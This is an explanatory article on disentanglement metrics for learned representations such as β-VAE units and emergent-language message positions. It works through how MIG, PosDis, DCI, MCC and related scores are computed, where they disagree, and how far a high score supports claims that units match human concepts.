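# Do Disentanglement Metrics Show That Learned Units Match Human Concepts?

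## Learned units, labelled factors and human concepts

Disentanglement metrics measure how closely the separate parts (units) of a machine-learning model's internal representation match, one to one, the properties (factors) that someone has labelled in the data, such as an object's size or colour. Researchers proposed many of these metrics in the late 2010s to compare image models, and have since applied such metrics to language models and to the codes that artificial agents invent. Researchers often treat a high score as evidence that people can understand what the units mean. Whether it is good evidence depends on how the units relate to the factors, and how both relate to the concepts that people use.

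### A small image model and its units

A neural network receives an image as a list of numbers. A black-and-white picture of 64 by 64 pixels is a list of 4,096 numbers, one per pixel. A single pixel reveals little about what the picture shows, since the same pixel may belong to a heart in one picture and to the background in the next. The network turns this list into another, usually much shorter list, called the *representation* of the image. Each entry in the representation is a *unit*, so a model with ten units describes every picture by ten numbers. In other systems, the unit may be a neuron, a position in a message, or a feature from a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites a model's activations as many features, few of them active at once). In each case, the unit is one coordinate whose value changes from input to input.

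Much of the work on disentanglement uses *dSprites*, a data set of simple drawings that Matthey, Higgins and colleagues released in 2017. Each image shows one white shape on a black background. A program varied five properties: the shape (square, ellipse or heart), its size (6 values), its rotation (40 values), and its horizontal and vertical position (32 values each). Every combination occurs exactly once, which gives 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 = 737,280 images. These five properties are the *generative factors* of the data. (The official list has a sixth, colour, but it is always white.) Because a program drew the images, researchers know the value of every factor in each one, which they almost never do for photographs.

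An *autoencoder* can learn a representation of these images without factor labels. Its encoder network compresses an image into the units, and its decoder network reconstructs the image from the units alone. Training adjusts both networks until the reconstruction is close to the original. Because ten numbers replace 4,096 pixel values, the encoder has to keep the information required for reconstruction. But the training goal doesn't determine how that information is arranged across the units. Horizontal position could be encoded in one unit or spread across all ten, as long as the decoder can undo the mixing.

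*Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) introduced the *variational autoencoder*, or VAE, which adds a constraint. For each unit, the encoder outputs a bell curve with a mean and a spread, and the decoder receives a random draw from it. Training penalises the distance between these curves and a fixed standard curve with mean 0 and variance 1, known as the prior. The penalty is zero for a unit whose curve matches the prior for every image. To carry information about the image, a unit's curve has to shift or narrow from image to image, and this increases the penalty. After training, researchers usually take the mean as the unit's value.

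Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, put a weight on that penalty. Training maximises

expected log-probability of the image given the units − β × divergence of the units from the prior,

and β = 1 gives back the ordinary VAE. Larger values make information dearer. Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, illustrated the effect with pictures of a blurry blob that differed only in where the blob was. An ordinary VAE spread the two coordinates over four units, while a model with β = 150 used two.

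Burgess and colleagues conjecture that a tighter budget sorts the factors into separate units because the factors affect pixel error by different amounts. Redrawing a shape a few pixels out of place adds a large error, while drawing it at slightly the wrong size adds a smaller one, so the model redraws images more accurately if it allots a different amount of capacity to each factor. It can only do so by giving them different units. They tested part of this on a simplified model that received the true dSprites factors directly. As they raised its capacity, it encoded position first, then size, then shape and finally rotation. The order follows from how much each factor contributes to an accurate redrawing, and the training goal doesn't measure what people find natural.

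### Disentanglement

The goal of separating the factors behind data is older than these models. In *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) observed that an image arises from the interaction of light sources, object shapes and surface materials. They proposed that a good representation should separate such factors while discarding as little information as practical, mainly to make later learning tasks easier. They left open how to turn this goal into a training objective.

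Higgins and colleagues describe a *disentangled representation* as one in which single units respond to changes in single generative factors and are relatively unaffected by changes in the others. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) point out in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the field has no universally accepted formal definition. Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Disentanglement*, divide the idea into properties that a representation can have independently of one another. *Modularity* means that each unit carries information about at most one factor, and *compactness* means that a single unit carries all the information about a factor.

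The dSprites model of Higgins and colleagues, which had ten units and β = 4, illustrates the distinction. To see what a unit did, they held the other nine fixed, varied that one across its range and watched how the decoder's image changed, a procedure called a latent traversal. One unit moved the shape sideways, another moved it up and down, and a third changed its size. Two others controlled rotation and seemed to encode the cosine and sine of the angle, but none of the five encoded which shape was shown.

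So rotation was not compact in this model, but it is hard to call that a defect. An angle stored as one number jumps between 359 degrees and 0 degrees, even though the two look almost the same in a picture. Carbonneau and colleagues use this case to argue that two units can represent an angle better than one. Higgins and colleagues found that units very commonly align with factors people find intuitive, but wrote that such alignment "is not guaranteed".

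### Entropy and mutual information

Watching pictures change is slow, and viewers may see what they hope to see, so researchers wanted numerical scores. Several of these scores are based on two quantities from information theory.

*Entropy* measures how uncertain a variable is before anyone looks at it. For a variable X whose values x have probabilities p(x),

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

and the unit of measurement is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, since a guess of "heads" is usually right, and a coin with two heads has none. In dSprites, where all values of a factor are equally frequent, horizontal position has log₂ 32 = 5 bits and shape has log₂ 3, or about 1.58.

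*Mutual information* measures how much of that uncertainty goes away once somebody knows another variable:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y),

where H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, after Y is known. Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of red, green, blue and yellow balls. The colour of a ball drawn at random has an entropy of 2 bits. A lamp lights up whenever the ball is red or green. Anyone who sees the lamp can rule out two colours and still has to guess between the other two, so 1 bit of uncertainty remains and the lamp carries 1 bit about the colour. If the lamp flickered at random it would carry none.

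The same reasoning applies with a factor in place of the ball and a unit in place of the lamp. In a cleanly separated dSprites model, the unit for horizontal position would carry close to 5 bits of information about that factor and none about size, rotation or shape. A score can summarise how these amounts compare across units and factors as a single number, typically between 0 and 1.

Mutual information does not depend on the form of the relation between a unit and a factor. Suppose a unit has 32 distinct values that stand for the 32 horizontal positions in jumbled order. It carries the full 5 bits about position, as much as a unit that rises steadily from left to right, but a person who moved it like a slider would see the shape jump back and forth across the picture. Carbonneau and colleagues make the related point that a steadily rising or falling relation allows intuitive navigation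 of a representation.

Modularity scores can also mislead when the labelled factors are correlated. dSprites contains every combination of factors equally often, so knowing a shape's size gives no clue to its position, but most datasets are not balanced in this way. Carbonneau and colleagues give the example of fruit pictures labelled by type and colour. People see type and colour as different concepts, but a fruit's colour depends on its type, so a unit that tracked only colour would still carry information about type and would score as less modular than it is.

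### From a high score to a system that people can check

A *human concept*, in the sense that matters here, is a category or property that people recognise, can name and can apply to new cases. "Heart-shaped" is one. The use of disentanglement scores as evidence of interpretability runs from the score to such concepts, and on to what people can do with them, in four steps:

1. The score is high.
2. So each unit tracks one labelled factor.
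3. So each unit matches a human concept.
4. So a person can use the units to understand and check the system.

Few papers state the full argument, but parts of it appeared early. Higgins and colleagues assumed that the generative factors are interpretable, and presented their metric as a measure of both the independence and the interpretability of the units. Recent papers also link disentanglement to interpretability. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a disentanglement score, among other measures, to assess whether a new kind of model has more interpretable representations. *Disentangled Skill Representations for Predictive Human Modeling* (2026) uses such scores to test whether a model of human skill breaks down into interpretable parts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) includes disentanglement among the interpretability metrics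 for a language model trained to detect a set of given concepts.

Each step can fail while the others hold, and a different kind of evidence bears on each.

Whether a disentanglement method scores well can depend on the metric, the data set and the training run. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models and evaluated them with six metrics. Five of the six metrics agreed strongly on dSprites but only mildly on some of the other data sets. The random seed and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. A claim that a method scores well therefore needs evidence from repeated runs, more than one metric and preferably more than one data set.

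**Does each unit track one factor?** A score cannot settle this by itself, as the β-VAE model shows. The metric devised by Higgins and colleagues measures how accurately a simple classifier guesses which factor the experimenter held constant. β-VAE with β = 4 scored 99.23 per cent, against 61.58 for an ordinary VAE and 100 for the true factors, even though it used two units for rotation. A stricter metric would penalise that. To find out what a metric responds to, researchers need representations whose structure they already know, and the simplest way to get them is to compute the units directly from the factors, without training. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) does this. In one construction each unit is a rescaled copy of a single factor, and in another every unit is a blend of them all. Since no training is involved, a low score for the first or a high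 score for the second must be a fault of the metric.

**Is a labelled factor a human concept?** The metrics take as given a list of factors that somebody drew up. For dSprites, the factors seem easy to match to human concepts, since "size" and "rotation" are ordinary words. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (2026) argues that the usual assumptions, that the factors are known and each has one dimension, do not hold for the complex concepts that models learn from natural data. Bengio and colleagues had given a reason for more confidence, at least for categories, by suggesting that people may have named the classes they did because the data form clusters there. Judging whether labelled factors are human concepts requires evidence from outside the model about how people sort, name and recognise things, and about whether other lists of factors would describe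 the same data equally well.

Evidence that a person can use the units has to include people performing a task, or at least an intervention with a visible result. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* that they knew of no earlier work comparing disentanglement measures with human notions of understandability. In their test, participants get a control for each unit and try to turn one image into another. People who understand what the controls mean are expected to do this more reliably and with less trial and error.

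For language models, the corresponding test is *steering*, in which an experimenter changes a unit's value inside the model and observes what happens to the output. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) label sentences for voice, tense, sentiment and subject domain, pick the unit that correlates best with one of these, and check whether changing that unit leaves the other three unchanged. Correcting a model through its units would require this independence, which a score computed only from correlations between units and labels does not test.

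## How MIG, PosDis and the other scores are computed

The mutual information gap (MIG) and positional disentanglement (PosDis) both start from a table of how many bits each unit carries about each labelled factor, with one row per unit and one column per factor. MIG compares the units within each column, while PosDis compares the factors within each row, so the same representation can score 1 on MIG and 0 on PosDis.

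### Five ways to encode colour and shape

Suppose a set of objects varies only in colour (red or blue) and shape (round or square), and the four combinations are equally frequent. Colour and shape then each have an entropy of 1 bit and are independent of each other. Here are five representations of these objects, with the entropy of each unit and the bits of information it carries about each factor.

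| Representation | Unit | Entropy | Bits about colour | Bits about shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 1: colour | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| | 2: shape | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Copied | 1: colour | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| | 2: shape | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| | 3: colour again | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Merged | 1: colour and shape | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| | 2: constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scrambled | 1: colour | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| | 2: colour XOR shape | 1 | 0 | 0 |
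| Colour only | 1: colour | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| | 2: constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first merged unit has four values, one for each combination, so its value gives both factors. The second scrambled unit is 1 for red squares and blue round objects and 0 for the rest, a combination called *exclusive or* (XOR). On its own, this unit reveals nothing about either factor, since half of the objects with a 1 are red and half are square. Together with the first scrambled unit, it gives the shape exactly. Only the colour-only representation loses information about the objects.

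### MIG: comparing units for each factor

MIG comes from Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*. For each factor, the calculation takes the unit that carries the most bits about it, subtracts what the second-best unit carries, and divides by the factor's entropy. The score is the average over factors:

MIG = (1/K) Σₖ [ I(z₍₁₎; vₖ) − I(z₍₂₎; vₖ) ] / H(vₖ)

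Here K is the number of factors, vₖ is one of them, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₂₎ are the two units with the most information about that factor. A unit's information about a discrete factor cannot exceed the factor's entropy, so the result lies between 0 and 1.

In the separate representation, the colour column contains a 1 and a 0, so its gap is 1. The shape column has the same gap, so MIG, the average of the two gaps, is 1. When a third unit copies colour, the two best units for colour both have 1 bit, so the colour gap is 0. The shape gap is still 1, so MIG drops to 0.5.

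The merged representation gets an MIG of 1. One unit carries the full bit about colour while the other carries none, and the same holds for shape. Because the calculation handles each column separately, it does not register that both gaps come from the same unit. Do and Tran (2019), in *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations*, proposed a score called JEMMIG to close this hole. For each factor it is

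H(z₍₁₎, vₖ) − I(z₍₁₎; vₖ) + I(z₍₂₎; vₖ),

where the first term is the joint entropy of the best unit and the factor, and lower is better. In the separate representation this comes to 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. The merged unit has a joint entropy of 2 bits with colour, so its value is 2 − 1 + 0 = 1, and the extra bit about shape counts against it.

Both remaining representations have an MIG of 0.5. In the scrambled one, no single unit carries any information about shape, so the gap for shape is 0, just as it is when the model has dropped shape. An MIG of 0.5 can therefore mean that a model duplicated a factor, stored it in a combination of units, or lost it.

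Chen and colleagues give two reasons for subtracting the second-best unit's share of each factor rather than just averaging the best unit's share. One is that units can blend factors. Suppose red and round count as −1, blue and square count as +1, and one unit holds the sum of the two numbers while the other holds their difference. Half of the time the sum is 2 or −2, which reveals both factors, and half of the time it is 0, which reveals neither. So the sum carries half a bit about each factor, and so does the difference. The best unit's share would average 0.5, even though neither unit represents a single factor. Subtracting the second-best unit's share, which is also 0.5, gives a MIG of 0.

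Their other reason is compactness: if one unit reliably tracks a factor, no other unit needs to carry information about it. The β-VAE model that stored rotation as a cosine and a sine falls short of that standard. A cosine or a sine alone usually leaves two possible angles, so each of these units carries roughly 4.3 of the 5.3 bits of entropy in the 40 rotation values of dSprites. Because the two units carry nearly the same amount of information about rotation, that factor adds almost nothing to the score. Chen and colleagues evaluated dSprites on four factors (size, rotation and the two positions), so a model that stored rotation this way but was otherwise perfect would score about 0.75.

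### PosDis: comparing factors for each position

Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2020), in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, adapted the information gap to codes that artificial agents invent. In their game, a network called Sender receives an object described by attributes, such as colour and shape, and writes a fixed-length message. A second network, Receiver, tries to reconstruct the object from the message. The units are the positions in the message, and a unit's value is the symbol that Sender puts there. The researchers wanted to measure whether each position encodes one attribute, as in "yellow triangle", where the first word gives the colour and the second gives the shape.

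For each position, the calculation takes the attribute that the symbol reveals most about, subtracts the bits for the second attribute, and divides by the entropy of the position:

PosDis = (1/L) Σⱼ [ I(sⱼ; a₍₁₎) − I(sⱼ; a₍₂₎) ] / H(sⱼ)

L is the number of positions, sⱼ is the symbol in position j, and a₍₁₎ and a₍₂₎ are the two attributes that sⱼ carries the most information about. A position that always contains the same symbol has an entropy of 0, which would make the denominator 0, so Chaabouni and colleagues leave such positions out.

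To compute PosDis, we treat the units of the five representations as message positions. The separate representation scores 1. The copied one also scores 1, because each of its three positions has an entropy of 1 bit and carries 1 bit about one attribute and nothing about the other. PosDis therefore doesn't penalize redundancy. The merged representation scores (1 − 1)/2 = 0, because its only varying position is equally informative about both attributes. The scrambled one scores 0.5, because its first position scores 1 and its second scores 0.

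Colour-only scores 1, even though Receiver could never learn from these messages whether an object was round. PosDis counts only positions that vary, and the one that varies here carries information only about colour. L also leaves out the constant position. If L included it, the score would be 0.5.

MIG thus rewards compactness, and PosDis rewards modularity. A miniature language that Chaabouni and colleagues wrote by hand separates the two properties in a less artificial way. It describes two attributes, each with four possible values, in messages of three symbols. The first two positions together encode the first attribute, as two binary digits can encode any number from 0 to 3, and the third position encodes the second attribute. PosDis is 1. MIG would be 0.5, the average of 0 for the first attribute, about which the first two positions carry 1 bit each, and 1 for the second. Chaabouni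 and colleagues consider such splitting harmless. They were interested in compositionality, the property that the meaning of a message follows from the meanings of its parts, and they regard a strict pairing of attributes with positions as arguably a separate matter.

They also defined bag-of-symbols disentanglement, or BosDis, for languages in which order carries no meaning, so that "cats and dogs" means the same as "dogs and cats". BosDis uses the same formula but replaces the symbol at each position with the number of times each symbol occurs in the message.

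A representation that scores exactly 1 on both MIG and PosDis pairs each factor with one unit and each varying unit with one factor. A PosDis of 1 means that every varying unit is fully determined by one factor and carries no information about the others. A MIG of 1 means that every factor can be determined from one unit and that no other unit carries information about it. Real models almost never reach 1 on either score, and intermediate scores don't guarantee this pairing.

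### Different formulas under the name PosDis

Denamganaï, Missaoui and Walker (2023), in *Visual Referential Games Further the Emergence of Disentangled Representations*, observe that the original PosDis suits the situation of a listener, who has the symbols and wants to recover the attributes. A speaker starts from the attributes and has to fit all of them into the message. For the speaker's side they define a second version, which sums over attributes:

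speaker-centred PosDis = (1/K) Σₖ [ I(s₍₁₎; vₖ) − I(s₍₂₎; vₖ) ] / H(vₖ)

This is the MIG formula with message positions as units. The copied language and the colour-only language both score 0.5 on it instead of 1. Denamganaï and colleagues consider the colour-only language's lower score the more important change, because a language that names only one of many attributes should not get a perfect score.

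Denamganaï and colleagues write that the speaker-centred version penalises any language without a one-to-one mapping between attributes and positions. But the merged representation puts both attributes in one position and still scores 1, for the same reason that its MIG is 1. The speaker-centred score therefore cannot replace the original, and they recommend reporting both.

Another version appeared without a new name. Kaszyński (2026), in *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties*, studies agents that describe physical properties, such as friction and elasticity, after watching videos. The preprint credits PosDis to Chaabouni and colleagues but prints a different denominator:

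(1/K) Σₖ [ I(mₖ; a₍₁₎) − I(mₖ; a₍₂₎) ] / [ I(mₖ; a₍₁₎) + ε ]

Here K is the number of message positions, mₖ is the symbol in position k, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The formula divides by the largest mutual information instead of the position's entropy, as the original does. For example, a position that uses four symbols equally often has 2 bits of entropy. If it carries 0.1 bit about colour and nothing about shape, almost everything in that position is noise or refers to something outside the list of attributes. The original formula gives 0.1/2 = 0.05, while Kaszyński's gives 0.1/(0.1 + ε), which is nearly 1.

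A symbol cannot carry more information about an attribute than its own entropy, so for any position that varies, the 2026 formula gives a value at least as high as the original (apart from the effect of ε). It measures how unevenly the information is divided between attributes, regardless of how little there is. This makes it vulnerable to sampling error, since even random symbols will seem slightly informative in a finite sample. If a random position with an entropy of 2 bits had estimates of 0.02 bits for colour and 0.005 for shape, the 2026 formula would give it about 0.75 and the original less than 0.01. Constant positions lower the score instead, because they count as 0 in Kaszyński's average, so the colour-only language falls from 1 to 0.5.

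When messages vary in length, *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 181 publications, divides the sum of the position scores by the average message length. This can push the result above the upper limit of 1. Suppose half of the objects are red and get the message "a", while the other half are blue and get "bbb". If a missing symbol counts as a blank, each of the three positions reveals the colour perfectly and scores 1. The average length is 2, so the result is 3/2. PosDis values from two papers are comparable only if both papers used the same denominator and treated constant positions the same way.

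### DCI: three scores from trained predictors

Eastwood and Williams proposed DCI, which stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (2018). Disentanglement corresponds to modularity and completeness to compactness. DCI therefore scores these two properties separately, while MIG and PosDis each measure only one of them.

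The method first trains one predictor per factor, using all units as input. Each predictor must be a type for which the importance of each input can be measured, such as a linear model or an ensemble of decision trees. This yields a table R, where Rᵢⱼ is the importance of unit i for predicting factor j.

To score a unit for disentanglement, divide its importances by their sum, so that they form a probability distribution over the factors, and subtract the entropy of that distribution from 1:

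Dᵢ = 1 − H(Rᵢ₁/Σₖ Rᵢₖ, …, Rᵢ_K/Σₖ Rᵢₖ)

The logarithm's base is the number of factors, so the entropy is at most 1. A unit scores 1 if it matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall score is a weighted average of the unit scores, D = Σᵢ ρᵢ Dᵢ, where ρᵢ is the unit's share of the total importance in the table. As *On the relationship between disentanglement and multi-task learning* (2021) points out, units that predict nothing barely affect the result because of these weights.

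Completeness is computed the same way, with the roles of units and factors swapped. For each factor, the importances of the units form a distribution, the base of the logarithm is the number of units, and the overall score is the unweighted average over factors. Informativeness is 1 minus the average prediction error.

Suppose the predictors for the scrambled representation are flexible enough to learn XOR. The colour predictor relies entirely on the first unit. The shape predictor needs both units, and we assume it relies on them equally. The first unit then has importance 1 for colour and 0.5 for shape, which gives it a disentanglement of about 0.08. The second unit matters only for shape, so its disentanglement is 1, but it has a quarter of the total importance. The average disentanglement, weighted by importance, is therefore 0.31. Completeness is 1 for colour and 0 for shape, which averages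 to 0.5. Informativeness is 1 because the predictors make no mistakes.

With linear predictors, informativeness drops to the level of the colour-only representation, because shape has no linear relation to colour or to colour XOR shape, and a linear model can predict it only at chance. *DCI-ES* (2022) notes this dependence on the predictor's capacity and proposes measuring it separately, as *explicitness*. Completeness also depends on the predictor in the copied representation. Its overall value is 0.68 if the predictor relies equally on both copies of colour, and 1 if it happens to use only the first.

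Published work differs on this choice. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) fits gradient-boosted trees, which add many small decision trees together, to 10,000 examples and tests them on 5,000. Do and Tran used LASSO, a linear method, and had to leave out the shape factor of dSprites because it is a category, not a quantity. Carbonneau and colleagues warn that scores based on predictors involve more such decisions than scores based on mutual information, and are more likely to vary between implementations.

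*How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) objects to the use of entropy. It argues that a unit should score well if it reflects one factor strongly and all the others equally weakly, and gives an example of this kind that DCI scores at 0.6. The same effect appears with four factors. A unit with importances of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 has a disentanglement of 0.32, while a unit with 0.7, 0.3, 0 and 0 gets 0.56, although its second factor is three times as important. A score based on the gap between the top two factors would rank the first unit higher.

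### MCC and three scores that use matching or prediction

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is common in research on identifiability, which studies when data and assumptions fix the learned factors up to harmless changes such as reordering and rescaling. The calculation has three steps. First, correlate every factor with every unit and drop the minus signs. Next, match each factor to a unit of its own, choosing the matching with the highest total correlation. Then average over the matched pairs:

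MCC = (1/K) max_π Σₖ | corr(vₖ, z_π(k)) |

where π ranges over all ways of assigning a different unit to each factor. Reordering the units, flipping their signs or stretching them leaves the result as it was. The ordinary correlation coefficient measures how closely two variables follow a straight line, so a curved relation lowers it. Some researchers use rank correlation, which accepts any steadily rising or falling relation.

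MCC ignores whatever is left unmatched. In the copied representation, colour and shape are each matched to a unit that correlates perfectly with them, so MCC is 1 regardless of the third unit. In the merged representation, only one factor can be matched to the informative unit. If that unit takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, and colour determines whether the value is in the lower or upper pair, its correlation with colour is 0.89. Shape is matched to a constant unit (counted here as a correlation of 0), so the average is 0.45. Renumbering the four values can halve this score, but wouldn't change mutual information. MCC can also be high for units that blend factors. The pair of units that hold the sum and the difference of colour and shape has an MIG and a PosDis of 0, but each unit correlates with each factor at 0.71, so MCC is 0.71.

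Three other scores appear often in comparisons of image models. The BetaVAE score uses the classifier test of Higgins and colleagues described earlier. The classifier's input is the absolute difference in each unit's value between two images that share one factor, averaged over pairs. The FactorVAE score, from Kim and Mnih's *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018), takes a batch of images that share one factor and finds the unit that varies least relative to its normal spread. The score is how often a majority-vote classifier identifies the shared factor from that unit. The SAP score (separated attribute predictability) tests how well each unit alone predicts each factor, then averages the gap between the best and second-best units across factors.

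BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores are classification accuracies, so their floor is chance accuracy rather than 0. Carbonneau and colleagues note that random guessing among M factors is right 1/M of the time, which is 0.5 when the two factors are colour and shape.

The table below gives the main scores for the five representations. For the DCI columns, the predictors are assumed to be flexible and to divide importance evenly between equally useful units. Informativeness is the share of correct predictions.

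| Representation | MIG | PosDis | DCI disentanglement | DCI completeness | DCI informativeness | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copied | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.68 | 1 | 1 |
| Merged | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Scrambled | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Colour only | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 (colour; undefined for shape) | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Large differences between scores also occur in trained models. In *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning*, Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2026) trained an existing type of image model ten times on pictures of simple three-dimensional shapes. On average, it scored 0.83 on DCI disentanglement, 0.92 on FactorVAE and only 0.22 on MIG. A reader who saw only the first two scores would think the problem was nearly solved. The formulas suggest that most units may encode mainly one factor while several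 units share the information about each factor, which would make modularity high and compactness low. The three averages alone cannot confirm this explanation.

### Estimating information for continuous units

Colour and shape have two values each, so we can count how often each combination occurs. The units of a VAE are continuous, so researchers have to choose how to estimate the entropy and mutual information. They usually divide the range of each unit into bins and treat the bin number as a discrete value. The number of bins can change the score considerably.

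Suppose a unit's values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 for red objects and between 0.5 and 1 for blue ones, and carry no information about shape. With two bins, the unit has 1 bit of entropy and carries 1 bit of information about colour, so it contributes 1 to PosDis. With 16 bins, its entropy rises to 4 bits but its information about colour stays at 1 bit, so its contribution falls to 0.25. MIG does not change, because it divides by the entropy of colour rather than the entropy of the unit.

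Too few bins can lower MIG, however. Ten bins can distinguish at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, so the 5 bits of horizontal position in dSprites can contribute at most about 0.66 even with a perfect unit. Too many bins can also lower MIG when data are scarce. If each bin contains a single image, the bin number identifies the image and therefore every factor, so even a unit of pure noise appears to carry full information about every factor. All units then tie and MIG falls to 0.

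The normalisation can also distort comparisons. Do and Tran point out that dividing by a factor's entropy favours unbalanced factors. A property that one object in a hundred has carries an entropy of about 0.08 bits, so a lead of 0.04 bits contributes 0.5 to the score, while a property that half of the objects have needs a lead of half a bit to contribute as much. They find a similar problem with dividing a unit's information by the unit's own entropy, because a unit that carries less information can score higher if its entropy is low enough. They recommend dividing by the logarithm of the number of bins instead, which is the same for all units.

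For VAEs, most scores use the mean of each unit's bell curve, but Do and Tran object that the mean can behave very differently from the random draw that the decoder receives. For example, a unit's bell curve might have a mean of 0.00 for red objects and 0.01 for blue ones, with a spread of 1 for both. With fine enough bins, the colour can be read perfectly from the mean, but a random draw reveals almost nothing about it, so the decoder could not have used this unit to get the colour right.

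Chen and colleagues use the curves themselves instead of the mean. Their estimator combines the curves of all images in the data set that share a factor value. It requires knowing how the factors generate the images, as researchers do for dSprites. Do and Tran's alternative, RMIG ("robust MIG"), starts from the images and needs only the probability of each label given the image. On dSprites it gives results similar to MIG.

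### The list of factors

All of these scores need labels. MIG, PosDis, DCI, MCC and SAP compare units with known factor values, and the BetaVAE and FactorVAE scores require somebody to select images that share a factor. The result therefore always depends on which factors are listed. If shape were missing from the list in the example, the colour-only and merged representations would both have a perfect MIG, and PosDis would have no second factor to subtract.

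When Chen and colleagues evaluated models on dSprites, they left shape out of the factors and treated it as noise. A model that didn't distinguish hearts from squares could still have reached an MIG of 1, and the β-VAE model described earlier had no unit for shape.

Do and Tran tried to measure disentanglement without labels. Their WSEPIN score measures how much information about the image each unit adds to what all the other units carry, and gives more weight to the more informative units. Among the models they compared, β-VAEs with β = 10 scored best. But they found that FactorVAE's units usually matched the true factors more accurately, even though they carried less information of their own. A unit can hold plenty of information that no other unit has without representing any of the true factors, and Do and Tran concluded that a proper evaluation should use those factors.

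## Tests on representations whose right answer is known

A score can be wrong even when the list of factors is complete. To find such errors, researchers score units computed directly from the factors. A *false positive* is a high score for a representation that lacks the property the metric is meant to measure, and a *false negative* is a low score for one that has it.

### Two requirements and their counterexamples

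Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke set out two requirements for metrics in the 2019 preprint *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* and its shorter version, *How Not to Measure Disentanglement*. They judged BetaVAE, FactorVAE and DCI on modularity, and SAP and MIG on compactness. A metric should give a high score to every representation that has the property it is meant to measure, and a low score to every one that lacks it. A single counterexample shows that a metric fails a requirement.

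Their counterexample for BetaVAE has three factors and three units. The first unit copies factor 1 or 2 at random, the second copies factor 2 or 3, and the third copies factor 1 or 3. No unit consistently copies one factor, yet the BetaVAE score is 0.997. Holding factor 2 fixed makes the first two units vary less, and fixing either of the other factors does the same to a different pair, so the classifier can identify the fixed factor by recognising which pair varies less.

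The test of FactorVAE used units that are weighted sums of three factors. The first unit is 0.5 times factor 1, plus 0.4 times factor 2, plus 0.5 times factor 3, and the other two are similar blends with slightly different weights. Fixing factor 1 removes about 38 per cent of the first unit's variance and about 24 per cent of the others'. The first unit therefore varies least, which identifies factor 1, and the same small imbalance identifies the other two factors. FactorVAE gives these blends a perfect score of 1.

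DCI disentanglement can score a poor representation too high because of how it weights units. Suppose one unit has an importance of 1 for the first factor and 0 for the second, while the other unit has 0.01 and 0.09. The second factor is almost absent from the representation, but the second unit has so little weight in the average that the score is 0.957. SAP can score a good representation too low when the relation between units and factors is curved. If each unit is its own factor raised to the fifteenth power, a straight line fits badly and SAP falls to 0.32, although the units are as separate as they could be.

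Of the five metrics, only MIG met both requirements, because Sepliarskaia and colleagues judged it on compactness alone. MIG is still high when a single unit carries two factors, as in the merged representation.

The longer version also proposes a replacement, 3CharM. It computes the gap between each unit's best and second-best factor, assigns each factor the largest gap among the units for which it is the best factor, and divides the sum of these gaps by the total entropy of the factors. The merged representation scores 0 and the colour-only one scores 0.5, both of which seem right. The copied representation scores 1, because 3CharM doesn't penalise spare copies.

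### Noise, blends and copies

Carbonneau and colleagues first trained β-VAEs with 36 combinations of β and number of units on two image data sets, and ranked the models by each metric. Many pairs of metrics agreed only weakly, and some ranked the models in roughly opposite orders. Two people tuning the same model with different metrics would have picked different settings, with no way to determine from the experiment who was right. For their other tests, the researchers used units computed from formulas.

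In one test, eight units started as exact copies of eight factors, and random noise gradually replaced them. Most scores fell to about 0 when only noise was left, but DCI with a linear predictor (Lasso) still gave more than 0.3 for both disentanglement and completeness. Lasso sets most of its weights to zero, and the few accidental weights that remain look like clean links between units and factors, even though the predictor predicts nothing. The test used 20,000 samples, so a shortage of data is very unlikely to explain these scores. Another weakness was that scores based on mutual information dropped quickly with moderate noise, because noise pushes values into neighbouring bins.

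A second test blended each factor with the next one. The BetaVAE score stayed perfect even when every unit was an equal mix of two factors, for the reason Sepliarskaia and colleagues had found. Several other scores dropped to 0 at that point, so they could not distinguish a unit that mixes two factors from one that mixes all eight. With eight factors, DCI gives a disentanglement of 0.67 for a unit that matters equally for two of them and 0 for a unit that matters equally for all of them.

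Carbonneau and colleagues also stored each factor in several units, without blending any factors:

| How the units store each factor | MIG | DCI completeness, Lasso | DCI completeness, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a sine and a cosine | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| As two copies | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| As four copies | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

As with the copied representation, completeness depends on the predictor, because Lasso uses only one copy while the random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) uses them all. MIG is 0 in all three rows, so it cannot distinguish two copies from four.

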